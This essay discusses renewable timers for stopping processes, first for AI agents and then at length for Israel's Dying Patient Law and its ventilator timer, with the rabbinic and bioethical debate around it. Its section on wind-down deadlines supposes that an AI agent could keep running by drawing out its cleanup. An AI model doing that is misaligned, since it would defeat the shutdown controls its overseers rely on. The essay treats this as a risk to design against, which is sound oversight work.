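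Leaving a software change half-finished can be worse than finishing it or never starting it. Suppose an AI agent is moving a shop's orders from an old database to a new one. Staff can find every order in the old database before the move and in the new one afterwards. If the agent's permission expires halfway, some orders will be in each database, and a program that looks in only one may send goods twice or not at all.

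Engineers can sometimes make a change all-or-nothing, so that an interruption leaves the original intact. This doesn't work for effects outside the system. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking access can't recall information someone has already received. An agent can send a cancellation after an order, but *Task-State Governance* (2026) notes that such compensating actions don't guarantee a complete return to the starting point.

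A stopped state that is safe for one machine may be unsafe when many machines enter it at once. During the San Francisco power cut, a car that waited at a junction avoided a risky crossing. But Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, observed that some stopped cars were blocking others. Axios warned that in an earthquake or fire, hundreds of stopped cars could block the emergency services.

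The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems "in a safe state", but Perez finds that it does not specify what counts as a safe state.

### Halt, pause, handover and staged wind-down

| Way of stopping | What happens when the term ends | Where it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | All activity ends as fast as possible | A mower blade, which is safe once still | It leaves work half done |
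| Pause | The process stops acting but keeps its place, so that it can resume | A task that can wait, especially if false stops are likely | Circumstances change before it resumes |
| Handover | Another person or system takes control | An aircraft or a train that has to keep moving | Nobody is ready to take over |
| Staged wind-down | The process takes on no new work and brings existing work to a safe point in a set order | A chemical plant, or a software change with many parts | It takes time, and the process keeps acting during it |

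A dead-man switch that hands over control should hand it to someone other than the operator whose absence or collapse triggered it. The designer has to name that person and check that they can take over in time.

A pause reduces the harm from a false stop. *Task-State Governance* describes software that freezes an agent between two steps and discards any action the agent was still preparing if a person has revised the task in the meantime. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends pairing every means of interruption with a procedure for safe resumption, in case the stop was unwarranted. Someone still has to check whether the paused task makes sense, because if an agent is paused on Friday just before buying a train ticket, the train may have left by Monday.

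A staged wind-down lengthens the overrun. If the process in the earlier example needed ten minutes to reach a safe point instead of five seconds to halt, the bound would rise from 67 seconds to 11 minutes and 2 seconds. An agent needs permissions to clean up after itself, so a timer that removes all of them at once makes a wind-down impossible. One solution is to end the agent's permission to start new work at a first deadline and its other permissions at a second. The second deadline should be fixed, or the agent could keep running by prolonging its cleanup.

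Designers can combine the four. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers be able to escalate from slowing down and pausing an agent to isolating it and then fully terminating it. After a missed renewal, an agent might pause for a day, resume if a late renewal arrives in that time, and otherwise shut down completely. Waymo changed its method during the power cut. It suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

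### A procedure for choosing and testing

The stopped state comes first, because the halting time depends on it.

1. **Stopped state.** List what the process could be in the middle of when its term ends, and choose a way of stopping that is acceptable for every item. To test it, let the timer expire at each of those points in a copy of the system, with the network and the main power off in some trials. Look at the result hours later as well as at once, and then try to resume.
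2. **Term.** Decide on the longest tolerable overrun and subtract the clock error and the halting time. What remains is the longest possible term. To test it, cut off renewals just after one has arrived, set the clock slow by the assumed error, and measure the time until the last outside effect. In most of Deochake's tests access ended within the calculated limit, but in a chain of three agents the last one lost access after 8.16 seconds, against a calculated 8.
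3. **Warning time.** Allow enough time for the renewer to receive the warning, consider whether the process should continue, and answer. Unannounced drills at night and on holidays show whether the allowance is realistic.
4. **Number of attempts.** Add chances to renew until the risk of a false stop is acceptable, using a cautious figure for dependence. To test them, disable possible shared causes one at a time, for example by switching off the mail server or sending the usual renewer home, and see whether a renewal still arrives.

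Suppose an AI agent issues refunds for a shop, and the owner can tolerate at most 27 hours of unwanted refunds. The owner chooses a wind-down in which the agent takes no new cases and finishes its open ones, which takes up to 30 minutes. The clock may be off by a minute, so the term can be at most 26 hours and 29 minutes. The owner sets it to 26 hours.

A manager renews the software's 26-hour term at nine every morning. If the manager misses a morning, the software phones a colleague at ten, and the wind-down begins at eleven unless the colleague renews. If the manager misses one morning in 1,000 and the colleague fails to respond to one such call in 20, the chance of a false stop in 30 days is about 0.15 per cent. A 24-hour term would shorten the longest overrun by two hours, but it would leave no time for the call and raise the chance of a false stop to 3 per cent.

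Sometimes no term meets both requirements. If the owner could tolerate only ten minutes of unwanted refunds, no manager could renew often enough and still think about each renewal. Software would have to issue the routine renewals, and the manager would need a way to order the agent to stop. The timer would then limit the damage if that order failed to reach the agent.

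## Fitting a timer to a ventilator: the Israeli law, the device and its use

Israel set out to fit ventilators with a renewable timer, an idea that came from a household device. Stopping a ventilator by mistake could kill the patient, and letting it run too long would prolong suffering that the patient had asked to end.

### From the Sabbath clock to the emergency room

Orthodox Jewish law forbids switching electrical devices on or off on the Sabbath, so many observant families set a timer, or Sabbath clock, the day before to turn the lights on and off. Rabbis have disagreed about what these timers may be used for. Gigi reports in the Hebrew lesson *Sabbath Clock* that Moshe Feinstein, a leading authority, wanted to allow them only for lights, because otherwise people could do every kind of work by timer and run whole factories on the Sabbath.

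In 1976 David Meir, the director of Shaare Zedek, a religious hospital in Jerusalem, proposed attaching similar clocks to ventilators. Barilan dates the proposal to 1978, but the rabbinic reply is dated June 1976. *The Respirator*, a set of lecture slides by Steinberg, reproduces the reply in Hebrew. *Medical frontiers in Jewish law*, a collection edited by Walter Jacob, also dates the proposal to 1976.

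Meir was concerned with accident victims, whom doctors had to put on ventilators at once, before knowing whether they had any chance. The machines could then keep pumping almost indefinitely. Meir suggested running them for 12 or 24 hours at a time while doctors did laboratory tests and took X-rays. The doctors would restart the machine as soon as it stopped if they found any hope, but would not have to if the patient's brain was crushed beyond recovery.

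Eliezer Waldenberg, a widely recognised authority on medicine in Jewish law, praised the plan and added the condition that, once the timer had stopped the ventilator, doctors test more than once whether the patient could breathe unaided. If the patient couldn't, Waldenberg thought the doctors had to leave the machine off, because more ventilation would bring only suffering.

Meir's timer was for patients who might never breathe on their own again and could not say what they wanted, and it gave their doctors time to make a diagnosis. The timer in the later law is for patients who have refused to have their lives prolonged, some of whom are fully conscious. According to Barilan, nobody acted on the original proposal for almost thirty years.

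### The committee and its compromise

Meanwhile, Israeli courts had begun to let patients come off ventilators. In 1996 a court granted the request of Itay Arad, who had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Two years later, when Arad depended on the machine, doctors disconnected it. In 2000 the health minister, Shlomo Benizri of the ultra-Orthodox party Shas, appointed a committee to draft a law, chaired by Avraham Steinberg, a rabbi and physician. The chapter *Advance Directives in Israel* (2023) says that some ultra-Orthodox politicians thought such rulings went too far, and suggests that the committee's appointment was a backlash against the courts.

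Steinberg's committee had 59 members, who worked for nearly two years in medical, philosophical, legal and religious subcommittees. Mordechai Halperin, the health ministry's head of medical ethics, later chaired a second committee on the timer itself. According to his Hebrew article *The Control System ("Timer") for Turning Ventilation into Cyclical Medical Treatment* (Halperin, 2008), all the members of Steinberg's committee agreed that not restarting a treatment that has already stopped can count as withholding it. A majority decided that doctors must not disconnect a ventilator, but may connect a patient to one for a period fixed beforehand, after which the machine stops automatically.

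Without such an exception, a ban on disconnection could have shortened lives. Ravitsky explained that some patients would refuse a ventilator for fear of never getting off it, and that doctors might hesitate to start one. In an emergency, families would also have to make an irreversible decision in a hurry.

Halperin consulted the rabbi Yehoshua Neuwirth, who replied in late 2001 by comparing the ventilator to a lamp and a Sabbath clock. On a festival, a person may add oil to a burning lamp, although everyone knows it will go out later, and may set a running Sabbath clock to stay on longer. Neuwirth therefore approved of supplying more air to a patient as long as nobody performed an act to stop it. On this view, each renewal is a new supply of air, and the end of the term is only the point at which the last supply runs out.

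Parliament passed the law in December 2005 by 22 votes to three, according to Siegel-Itzkovich's Jerusalem Post article *Living wills law to take effect soon*. The law came into force a year later.

### How the law turns ventilation into cycles

Section 21 of *The Dying Patient Law, 2005* bans withdrawing continuous treatment but permits not renewing cyclical treatment. The ban on withdrawing continuous treatment holds even if a competent patient asks for it to stop.

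Under Section 3, treatment that would naturally run without interruption counts as cyclical if someone planned in advance to give it in cycles using suitable technology. The definition of continuous treatment then excludes it. The definitions don't mention timers, but a ventilator with a timer fits the definition of cyclical treatment. When the timer runs out, one cycle ends, and carers who leave the ventilator off are declining to start the next.

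Another exception in Section 21 needs no timer. It lets carers decline to resume continuous treatment that stopped unintentionally or that someone stopped lawfully. If a ventilator fails, for instance, they may not have to restart it for a patient who meets the law's other conditions. It is less clear whether they may leave the ventilator off after a nurse briefly disconnects the tube to suck mucus out of the airway. Steinberg lists this among the options in Jewish law but marks it as debatable.

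The definition's phrase "in advance" leaves open whether a patient already on an ordinary ventilator can be moved to a timer. In Halperin's account, the committee's majority wanted the stopping time set before the patient was connected to any ventilator. Under that rule, an accident victim whom doctors had put on an ordinary ventilator at night could never benefit from a timer unless the hospital used timers for everyone. Barilan imagines patients moving to a timer later, and according to the registration of an Israeli trial, the law allows this. One argument for this wider reading is that section 21 forbids acts liable to cause death, and changing a patient over without a break in ventilation is not in itself such an act.

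### Who qualifies, and whose wish counts

The law applies to a patient with an incurable condition who, in the responsible physician's judgment, will live no more than six months even with treatment. Because a ventilator can keep someone alive for years, the words "even with treatment" exclude many people who might want a timer. Kamir (2024), in the Hebrew article *To Die with Dignity*, gives the example of Ariel Sharon, the Israeli prime minister who fell into a coma in 2006 and died eight years later. Under this definition, he was a dying patient only for about the last six months of his life. *Advance Directives in Israel* also notes that people with ALS or dementia often fall outside the law.

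The law presumes that every patient wants to go on living, and any doubt counts in favour of life. What can overturn the presumption depends on the patient:

- A competent patient aged 17 or over has to say so explicitly. Carers must then respect this, although they also have to make a reasonable effort to persuade the patient to accept oxygen, food and fluids.
- For an adult who can no longer decide, an earlier written directive can settle the matter, or a representative whom the patient appointed, or an ethics committee. If there is none of these, the physician decides after considering what someone close to the patient declares the patient would want. Carers may withhold ventilation from an incompetent patient only if the patient is also suffering significantly.

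Under Section 22, if someone takes a disagreement to an ethics committee, the physician must keep the patient alive in the meantime, if possible by treatment that is not continuous. A ventilator on a timer would suit this requirement well, because a patient put on an ordinary ventilator during the dispute might have to stay on it even if the committee ruled against prolonging life.

Barilan criticises the law for not requiring a formal evaluation of a patient who refuses life support, such as a check for treatable distress. Halperin's committee wanted a psychiatrist to approve any decision that would mean the patient's death.

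### Two descriptions of the device

When the law passed, newspapers described a timer with a daily cycle. The Washington Times (2005) explained that somebody would normally override the alarm and keep the ventilator running. Halperin's committee, which had to work out how to build such a device, specified a much longer cycle.

| | As newspapers described it | As Halperin's committee specified it |
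|---|---|---|
| First term | 24 hours | One to three months |
| Renewal | An extension at any time, on request | Another term as long as the first, six months, or one week |
| Warnings | A light or alarm after 12 hours | One or two weeks before the end, 24 hours before, two hours before, and at the stop |
| At the end | The ventilator turns off | The machine stops breathing for the patient but still gives slight support |

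The long first term was meant to let patients get used to the ventilator before anyone decided to let it stop. But a patient with a three-month term who decided after three weeks that treatment should end would stay on the ventilator for about ten more weeks, because none of the three renewal options shortens a term that has already begun. Weekly renewals after the first term would cut the longest wait to seven days.

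The first warning gives everyone time for an orderly discussion, the second prompts an urgent one if they haven't had it, and the third leaves two hours to prevent the stop. The last alarm sounds as the ventilator stops, and staff can silence it only after checking that someone has approved not intervening. Staff therefore have to confirm that the stop was intended, even though nobody touches the ventilator to stop it.

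To make mistakes less likely, the committee also required whoever sets a term to confirm it twice on the screen, and discussed requiring an authorisation code. It made an exception for an emergency extension just before the term ends. An emergency extension was also the only decision that staff could document afterwards instead of beforehand. These exceptions would make it easy to keep the patient on the ventilator in a crisis.

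### What happens to the patient's breathing

A ventilator normally pushes air into the lungs a set number of times a minute. In the Israeli trial, the timer was to switch the machine to *continuous positive airway pressure* (CPAP) instead of turning it off. Under CPAP, the machine holds a steady, slight pressure that helps keep the airway open, but the patient has to do all the breathing.

Halperin's committee specified a related setting called pressure support, in which the machine adds a small push, at a pressure of 5 to 8 centimetres of water, to each breath the patient begins. Breathing through a ventilator tube takes more effort than breathing without one, and the support compensates for this so that the equipment itself does not hasten death.

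Once the ventilator has stopped, someone who can breathe a little may live on, but a completely paralysed patient will die. Barilan points out that almost all patients on ventilators have some capacity to breathe, and that doctors are often wrong about who will survive. The doctors of Karen Ann Quinlan, an American patient, swore in court that she would die if disconnected, but she lived for another nine years.

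### Reversing the safety design

Halperin briefly mentions a further obstacle. Ventilators can have a backup called apnoea ventilation, which starts ventilating a patient who stops breathing. This backup would have to be off after the timer ran out, or the machine would resume ventilation when the patient stopped breathing.

Throughout the project, the timer conflicts with the design of the ventilator, which is built not to stop. Barilan traces this design to the early use of ventilators for people under anaesthetic and polio patients, who were expected to recover and for whom a failure would be catastrophic. Barilan argues that if ventilators had first been used to ease the last days of the dying, the lack of an easy way to take patients off them would have looked like a serious defect.

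The risk of a missed renewal depends heavily on the length of the term. Israel later budgeted for ten timers. If ten patients were on 24-hour terms and carers missed one renewal in 1,000, the rate assumed earlier, there would be about a 26 per cent chance of at least one missed renewal in a month. With three-month terms, the chance would be about 0.3 per cent. Alarms would prevent some missed renewals from causing false stops, but the difference strongly favours the committee's slower design.

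Using timers only for patients who ask for them would reduce the number of people at risk. But a malfunctioning timer, or a machine given to the wrong patient, could still kill someone who wanted to live. Barilan suspects that lawmakers gave such patients too little weight because people tend to do more to help an identifiable sufferer than to prevent an accident to someone they can't yet name. If patients are separated, staff might also give those on timers lower priority for scarce intensive care before they have expressed any wish to die.

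Hospitals already had a machine that could have served the same purpose. They move patients between rooms on ventilators driven by the pressure in an oxygen cylinder, which someone has to replace when it runs out, so each cylinder could count as one cycle. According to Barilan, the committee that drafted the law never discussed this, perhaps because people saw these ventilators as life-saving equipment and would have had to disable their alarms. Steinberg's slides do list connecting a patient to an oxygen cylinder as an option in Jewish law.

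### The trial, and whether a timer has ever been used

Halperin's committee planned to test the device first on ventilators without patients, then on people with ALS who would agree to ventilation only if they could come off it later. Halperin saw no ethical problem with this, since without the trial some of these patients might have refused the ventilator and died sooner. But the law often did not count such patients as dying. A six-month renewal also suits someone with ALS better than a patient expected to die within six months.

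By 2013 the device was still not ready. The engineering department of Sheba Medical Center, near Tel Aviv, had developed the timers, and the health ministry had allocated 50,000 shekels for each of ten timers for government hospitals. The price was expected to fall eventually to 10,000 shekels. In Siegel-Itzkovich's *Timer to turn off patient ventilators in hospitals being tested*, Charles Sprung, who ran an intensive care unit at Hadassah, a hospital in Jerusalem, said that technical problems had plagued the devices. He could not predict when they would become available.

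Sprung proposed testing the timer in two steps. The first would use mannequins and then patients, without letting the timer turn off the ventilator, to check that the timer didn't disturb the ventilator or shut it down unexpectedly. The second, showing that the timer could stop ventilation, would need separate ethical approval. The first step had received initial approval by then.

Hadassah Medical Center registered a trial of the timer, *Safety of the Automatic Respiration Transfer System- Timer* (NCT01735292), and planned to include 20 patients already on ventilators. Doctors would record the patients' vital signs, oxygen levels and the pressure and volume of the air, and check whether the timer switched to CPAP at the set time. The registration gives no results and lists the trial's status as "Unknown", which registries use when a study's planned end has passed and nobody has updated its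 record. Barilan wrote in March 2015 that Hadassah's ethics board had approved a pilot study only a few weeks earlier, more than nine years after the law passed.

There is no evidence that a timer has ever ended a patient's ventilation. A hospital might have used one without publishing it, but the unfinished trial and the technical problems make this unlikely.

In a survey of 100 hospital doctors that Siegel-Itzkovich reported in 2013, only 26 per cent knew that they were responsible for telling patients about the law, and 88 per cent said they did not do so because they lacked time. About 3,000 Israelis had registered a living will with the health ministry.

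In *Making Decisions About Artificial Ventilation at the End of Life*, Gilbar and Karako-Eyal (2017) interviewed Israeli physicians and found that some departed from the legal limits on withdrawing ventilation. Their practice departed furthest from the law when a patient asked to stop, when they had to decide in an emergency, and when relatives took part in the decision. These are largely the situations for which the committee had wanted a timer.

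### Turning the ventilator down instead

Courts have since allowed doctors to end ventilation by another method. In November 2014 the Tel Aviv district court considered the request of a man with ALS who could move only his eyes. He was not close to death, so the Dying Patient Law did not cover him. With the attorney general's consent, the court let doctors gradually lower the ventilator's breathing rate to a minimum.

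According to the Library of Congress' *Euthanasia under Israeli Law*, doctors had to establish beyond reasonable doubt that the patient wanted to proceed, and to sedate him so that he did not suffer. They also had to avoid monitoring his blood oxygen, presumably so that a falling reading would not prompt anyone to turn the ventilator up again.

A group called the Movement for a Jewish State criticized the ruling, fearing that it would undo the compromise reached in 2005 and lead to mercy killing. Uri Shtruzman, a retired judge of the same court, thought only an enlarged panel of the Supreme Court should decide such a question. Steinberg, however, lists gradually reducing a ventilator's settings among the options that Jewish law allows, and does not mark it as debatable.

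A second case followed in 2025. Michael Podolsky, who was 44 and also had ALS, had spent about three years on a ventilator and communicated with his eyes through a computer. He feared losing this last ability and being unable to tell anyone what he wanted. He petitioned the court in early July with three medical opinions, one from a psychiatrist, and the court granted the petition in mid-July.

According to Ynet's *ALS patient undergoes court-approved euthanasia at Sheba hospital*, doctors were to lower the ventilator's rate and oxygen concentration in steps, until the oxygen reached 21 per cent, the level in ordinary air. The judge, Amir Lukashinsky Gal, reasoned that this was passive rather than an active disconnection, because it reduced treatment to a minimum and added none of the measures that would normally sustain it. The judge also relied on the Patients' Rights Law, because the plan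 did not force treatment on someone who refused it.

This method is a stop on command, carried out in stages. A doctor has to act at every stage, whereas the timer was meant to make any such act unnecessary. But the patient does not have to wait for a set period to end, and the doctor can ask about his wishes at the last moment. The judge required the doctor to ask Podolsky again before lowering anything, and to go ahead only if he clearly said yes.

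Podolsky died at Sheba, the hospital whose engineers had developed the timers. Even a working timer might not have helped him, because the law may require someone to set the stopping time before the ventilator is first connected, and he had been connected about three years before he died.

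## Judging whether the ventilator timer avoids withdrawing treatment

Whether a timer avoids withdrawing treatment depends on what makes withdrawing wrong. If it is wrong because the patient dies sooner, a timer doesn't avoid the wrong, since the patient still dies sooner. If it is wrong because of what somebody does to bring about the death, another way of stopping treatment might avoid it. Ravitsky based her 2005 defence of the Israeli timer on this possibility.

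### Why the procedure can matter apart from the outcome

According to Ravitsky, Jewish law judges how a treatment ends as well as the result. It can therefore accept that a suffering patient's ventilation should end and still forbid a doctor to disconnect the machine. Barilan reports in *Is the clock ticking for terminally ill patients in Israel?* that the rabbis and secular ethicists behind the Israeli proposal all thought it good for some terminal patients to die. The rabbis objected to direct and active steps that shorten life.

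Ravitsky compares disconnecting the ventilator to convicting a defendant with evidence that the police obtained illegally. The defendant may be guilty and deserve conviction, but the court still shouldn't rely on that evidence. If the police can prove the same facts lawfully, the objection disappears. The timer likewise offers a permitted route to an outcome that was acceptable all along. Ravitsky adds that Jewish law often uses such routes because they let it adapt to new circumstances without contradicting earlier rulings.

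### The candle and the indirect act

The ban on disconnection draws on the image of a dying person as a flickering candle that nobody may touch. The candle will soon go out by itself, but even a light touch can put it out now. The ban therefore covers much more than obvious killing. A 16th-century text quoted in *An explanation and analysis of how world religions formulate their ethical decisions* (Setta and Shemie, 2015) forbids pulling away a dying person's pillow or mattress to speed the death. Ravitsky cites the scholar Noam Zohar, who concludes that the wrong consists in doing something that amounts to putting out the candle, and can't consist in the patient's being dead a little earlier.

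The same text allows people to remove something that is delaying death, such as the noise of a woodchopper near the house or salt on the dying person's tongue. Much of the rabbinic disagreement about ventilators is over whether a ventilator supports the patient, as a pillow does, or only delays the soul's departure, as the salt does. It may be removed only in the second case.

The case for a timer also rests on indirect causation. Barilan explains that Jewish law may permit indirect and passive action to get round a prohibition, at least "in times of necessity". The person who sets a ventilator's timer acts hours or weeks before the mechanism stops the machine, and anyone who then lets the timer run out does nothing to the machine. Neuwirth compares setting the timer to adding oil to a lamp. On that view, even setting it is harmless, because it supplies the patient with more air.

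Without the condition of necessity, doctors could use a timer whenever disconnection was forbidden, and little of the ban might remain. Feinstein had a similar fear about Sabbath clocks.

### The range of rabbinic opinion

Cherlow, Ganzel and Baruchi write in *Artificial Respiration*, a set of rulings from the Israeli rabbinical organisation Tzohar, that most authorities forbid stopping a ventilator if this speeds death. The three rabbis recommend, in principle, connecting a patient in danger to a ventilator that runs for fixed intervals, so that people can decide later whether to resume, but they add that this technology does not currently exist. Their notes cite work from 2019, so hospitals apparently still had no timer at least 13 years after parliament passed the law.

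Cherlow and colleagues also accept a method much like the one the Israeli courts chose. Doctors may lower the ventilator's rate and reduce the oxygen to about 21 per cent if at least three of the patient's vital systems have failed, and the patient is in pain and is known not to want to go on living. The patient must still be breathing at the lower rate, and the doctors must expect the change not to cause immediate death.

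Not every authority accepts the timer. Loike, Flaum and Kadish (2026), in *The Halakhic Heartbeat at the Edge of Life*, write that "some" permit letting it run out, while others require doctors to prolong life by all necessary means. They cite a ruling by Feinstein that this duty extends even to moments of life, whatever the prognosis. If doctors must keep supplying air, failing to press the reset button breaches that duty just as switching off the machine would.

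J. David Bleich, another Orthodox authority, allows treatment to stop only when a patient will die within 72 hours. Setta and Shemie report that he regards stopping it for anyone else as homicide, however good the intention. Israeli law covers patients with up to six months to live, so many who qualify for a timer would fall outside his exception. Setta and Shemie describe Feinstein as somewhat more flexible, since he extended the period to a few weeks. Feinstein also suggested checking whether a patient could breathe while the ventilator was off for servicing, and restarting it if there was any sign of breathing. Neither rabbi is reported here to have rejected a timed ventilator, but one would be hard to reconcile with their views on the duty to treat.

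Other authorities do not need a timer because they permit disconnection in some circumstances. Cherlow and colleagues name Hayyim David HaLevi and Baruch Rabinowitz, who held that a ventilator is an external aid, so disconnecting it only removes something that delays death. HaLevi compared the ventilator to the salt on the tongue. Conservative Judaism, which treats Jewish law as binding but interprets it more flexibly than Orthodoxy does, also allows doctors to withhold or withdraw treatment over a much longer period, up to a year or more.

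Scholars disagree about whether Waldenberg, the rabbi who approved the original plan for ventilator timers, allowed doctors to disconnect a ventilator. According to Setta and Shemie, he forbade them to turn one off even to check for breathing, since this might end the patient's life, and he favoured timers because he could not endorse "an act of commission". But in a 2004 paper, Barilan reads one Waldenberg responsum, or written answer to a legal question, as saying that doctors have no duty to use artificial life support and may disconnect it, and that they might even have a religious duty to do so when the patient is suffering. Barilan complains that many writers on Jewish bioethics ignore this responsum in favour of others by Waldenberg.

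The two readings may be compatible. Cherlow and colleagues cite Waldenberg for the rule that a doctor must do everything possible as long as the patient can survive unaided. Until doctors know whether a patient can breathe unaided, they would have to keep the ventilator connected, and a timer would let them find out without disconnecting it. If repeated tests showed that the patient couldn't, the duty to ventilate would end. On this interpretation, Waldenberg valued the timer mainly as a permissible way to make a diagnosis. His approval would then be weaker support for the modern timer, which is for patients who have decided to stop ventilation.

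### Whether the timer disguises a forbidden act

Ravitsky considers the objection that a timer makes withdrawing treatment look like withholding it, which she describes with a quoted phrase, "displacement of ethics by trickery". If disconnecting a patient is wrong, doctors with timers could do in practice what their principles forbid, and a sound moral intuition might weaken.

She replies that the objection misunderstands the prohibition. She says Jewish law prohibits human intervention that ends a patient's life, and the timer removes that intervention. Because the law doesn't require prolonging a suffering patient's life in all circumstances, the timer isn't an excuse for evading such a requirement. This reply works for people who accept both that the treatment may end and that how it ends matters. It gives no reason to use a timer to people who think the manner makes no difference, and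 it won't persuade people who think the treatment must continue.

The comparison with tainted evidence also suggests how to tell a real change of procedure from a new name for the old one. A search warrant makes a real difference because a judge has examined the police's reasons for the search. Halperin's committee wanted its timer to bring similar benefits, including weeks of warning, documented decisions and a check that staff intended the ventilator to stop. If a doctor decided to end a patient's treatment and then set a timer for five minutes, the timer would only delay the withdrawal.

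### How the machine decides what counts as an act

In *Rethinking the withholding/withdrawing distinction*, Barilan argues that the line between acting and refraining depends on how engineers happened to build the machine. In some of the first artificial ventilation systems, assistants pumped air into patients' lungs from paper bags. Staff still squeeze a bag by hand in disasters, when they lack machines or electricity. Each squeeze is a deliberate act, and helpers regularly have to take turns because their hands tire. A helper could end the treatment just by refraining from the next squeeze.

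Once a motor replaced squeezing by hand, someone had to disconnect the ventilator to end treatment. Barilan therefore calls active disconnection an artefact of automation. Ventilators driven by oxygen cylinders support this view, since a carer can end treatment by not replacing an empty cylinder. Whether ending treatment requires an act or an omission may therefore depend on the ventilator, even when two patients have the same illness and the same wish.

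Barilan connects this with research on framing, which shows that the way a choice is presented affects what people choose. Many more people agree to donate their organs when they are donors by default than when they have to sign up, although they are equally free in both cases. Similarly, a ventilator that runs until someone stops it makes continued treatment seem normal and stopping seem like an exception that needs a special reason.

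A defender of the timer can accept all this. Whether someone performs a forbidden act often depends on the equipment. For example, a rule against breaking locks doesn't apply to a door without a lock, even if the builder left the lock off by chance. If only the act of switching off is wrong, a machine that makes that act unnecessary avoids the wrong.

However, this defence makes the choice of machine morally important. If hospitals had both kinds of ventilator, a doctor who connected a patient to an ordinary one would rule out the only permitted way to stop treatment later. Lawmakers would then have to decide who receives a timer, and when, as carefully as they wrote the rules about disconnection.

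Barilan would prefer people to ask what ventilation is for when a patient can't recover. He thinks lawmakers focused so much on contact between doctor and machine that they neglected other parts of the patient's care. The law allows engineers to develop a timer, but it contains no explicit right to hospice care, because the finance ministry opposed one. Barilan worries that some patients, especially poor ones, might let their ventilation end when good hospice care would have made them willing to continue.

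### When a ban on stopping discourages starting

Barilan shares Ravitsky's concern that a ban on disconnection can shorten lives. He imagines an 85-year-old woman whose failing heart has caused fluid to build up in her lungs for the third time in a year. Last time, doctors struggled for a long time to get her off the ventilator. If she could easily have it disconnected later, she might accept it again and see whether she improved within a few days. If nobody may disconnect it, she may prefer to die now rather than risk weeks of suffering on the machine.

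The patient is hypothetical, and Barilan gives no figures for how many people reason like this. But doctors may be reluctant for the same reason. Wilkinson, Butcherine and Savulescu (2019) point out in *Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test* that doctors who think they would find it very hard to stop a treatment may decide not to start it, even for a patient who would want it and might benefit.

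Barilan argues that if the ban is meant to protect the integrity of the medical profession rather than to save lives, then a profession that calls itself altruistic is putting its own integrity above its patients' lives, dignity and freedom from suffering.

The Israeli committee intended the timer to solve this problem, but so far patients have been subject to the ban without having the timer. Even the timer that Halperin's committee specified would not suit the woman in the example, because its first term lasts one to three months and she wants to try the ventilator for a few days. This long first term protects patients from false stops, but it would leave her with much of the fear that the timer was supposed to remove.

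### Whose rights the timer protects

Shalev (2009), in *End-of-Life Care in Israel*, criticises the law for replacing an approach based on patients' rights with one based on doctors' duties and the sanctity of life. Earlier court decisions had recognised rights to have treatment withheld or withdrawn. Shalev argues that the new law restricts these rights but hides the restrictions behind procedures and "culturally unique legal artifices". For example, a competent patient who asks to come off a ventilator may have to stay on it.

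Shalev holds that the right to refuse treatment protects a person's body. Treating patients against their will violates that right whether or not the treatment has already begun, so on this view the distinction between withholding and withdrawing treatment is irrelevant to the patient. The timer's defenders focus instead on what the doctor does to the machine.

Ravitsky gives a partial answer in her article. She writes that Israel does not share the English-speaking world's strong consensus that individual autonomy comes first, and that it tries to balance autonomy against communal values. She agrees that keeping patients on ventilators against their will would be disturbing, and presents the timer as a way to avoid it.

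But a timer lets patients choose again only at the end of a term. In Shalev's terms, any treatment that continues after a patient wants it stopped is treatment without consent, so a timer with a term of months would only partly meet her objection.

### The view that withholding and withdrawing are equivalent

If there is no moral difference between withholding and withdrawing treatment, nobody needs a timer to turn one into the other. Many in Western bioethics hold that there is no difference, and *Burying our mistakes* cites guidance from the American Medical Association and Britain's General Medical Council as examples. Wilkinson and Savulescu (2012), in *A costly separation between withdrawing and withholding treatment in intensive care*, call this view the *equivalence thesis*: if it is ethical to withhold a treatment, it is also ethical to withdraw it.

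Wilkinson and colleagues (2019) defend the thesis with the case of Paula, a baby born after 23 weeks of pregnancy with about a 40 per cent chance of survival. Her doctors would have agreed not to resuscitate her, but the labour was so rapid that her parents had little time to think, and they asked for everything possible. A week later, her chances are the same. Her parents conclude that with more time they would have refused resuscitation, and they ask the doctors to stop treatment. The doctors refuse because they have already started it.

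Wilkinson and colleagues find no ethical difference between the two moments, because Paula's interests, her prognosis, the likely result of stopping and the doctors' reasons for stopping are the same at both. They add that the doctors' position has absurd consequences. If Paula's ventilator came loose by accident, the doctors might feel entitled to leave it disconnected, although they would refuse to disconnect it themselves. The Israeli law makes a similar exception for treatment that stopped unintentionally.

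The thesis applies only if everything else is equal, which may not be the case. A patient's prognosis may have changed since treatment began, and removing an implanted pacemaker against the patient's will is far more intrusive than declining to implant one. Lars Ursin, a critic of the thesis, argues that doctors who start a treatment take on a responsibility that they can't simply give up. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that doctors are often already responsible for a patient before a particular treatment begins and remain so after it ends.

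Wilkinson and colleagues also recognise that some patients and families would agree to withhold a treatment but not to withdraw it, and that this gives doctors a reason to treat the two differently in those cases. A supporter of equivalence could therefore offer a timer to a patient who believes disconnection is forbidden. But Wilkinson and colleagues say doctors should not impose their own preference for withholding on a patient who doesn't share it. By the same reasoning, a patient who sees no difference between withholding and withdrawing should not have to wait for a timer.

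People reach the equivalence view for opposing reasons. In the debate that Gilbar and Karako-Eyal review, Andrew McGee argues that a doctor who withdraws ventilation only stops holding the disease back, like a doctor who stops squeezing a bag. Barilan's example is similar, but McGee uses his to argue that disconnecting a machine is already a kind of withholding. Franklin Miller, Robert Truog and Dan Brock object that turning off a ventilator causes the death of a patient who depends on it.

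### How doctors and the public see the difference

Many doctors feel a difference between withholding and withdrawing treatment even where professional guidance recognises none. *US Physicians' Opinions about Distinctions between Withdrawing and Withholding Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Chung, Yoon and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey posted to 2,016 practising American doctors in 2010. Of the 1,880 who were eligible, 1,156 replied. Among those who replied, 61 per cent found withdrawing psychologically harder than withholding, and 59 per cent thought it typically more problematic ethically.

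Yet 93 per cent agreed that doctors should always comply with a competent patient's request to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. So most of the doctors who disliked withdrawing treatment did not think their discomfort entitled them to refuse. Doctors who were more religious were more likely to see an ethical difference but no more likely to find withdrawal psychologically harder, so the discomfort seems to have sources besides religion. Doctors with more experience of dying patients were less likely to report either an ethical or a psychological difference.

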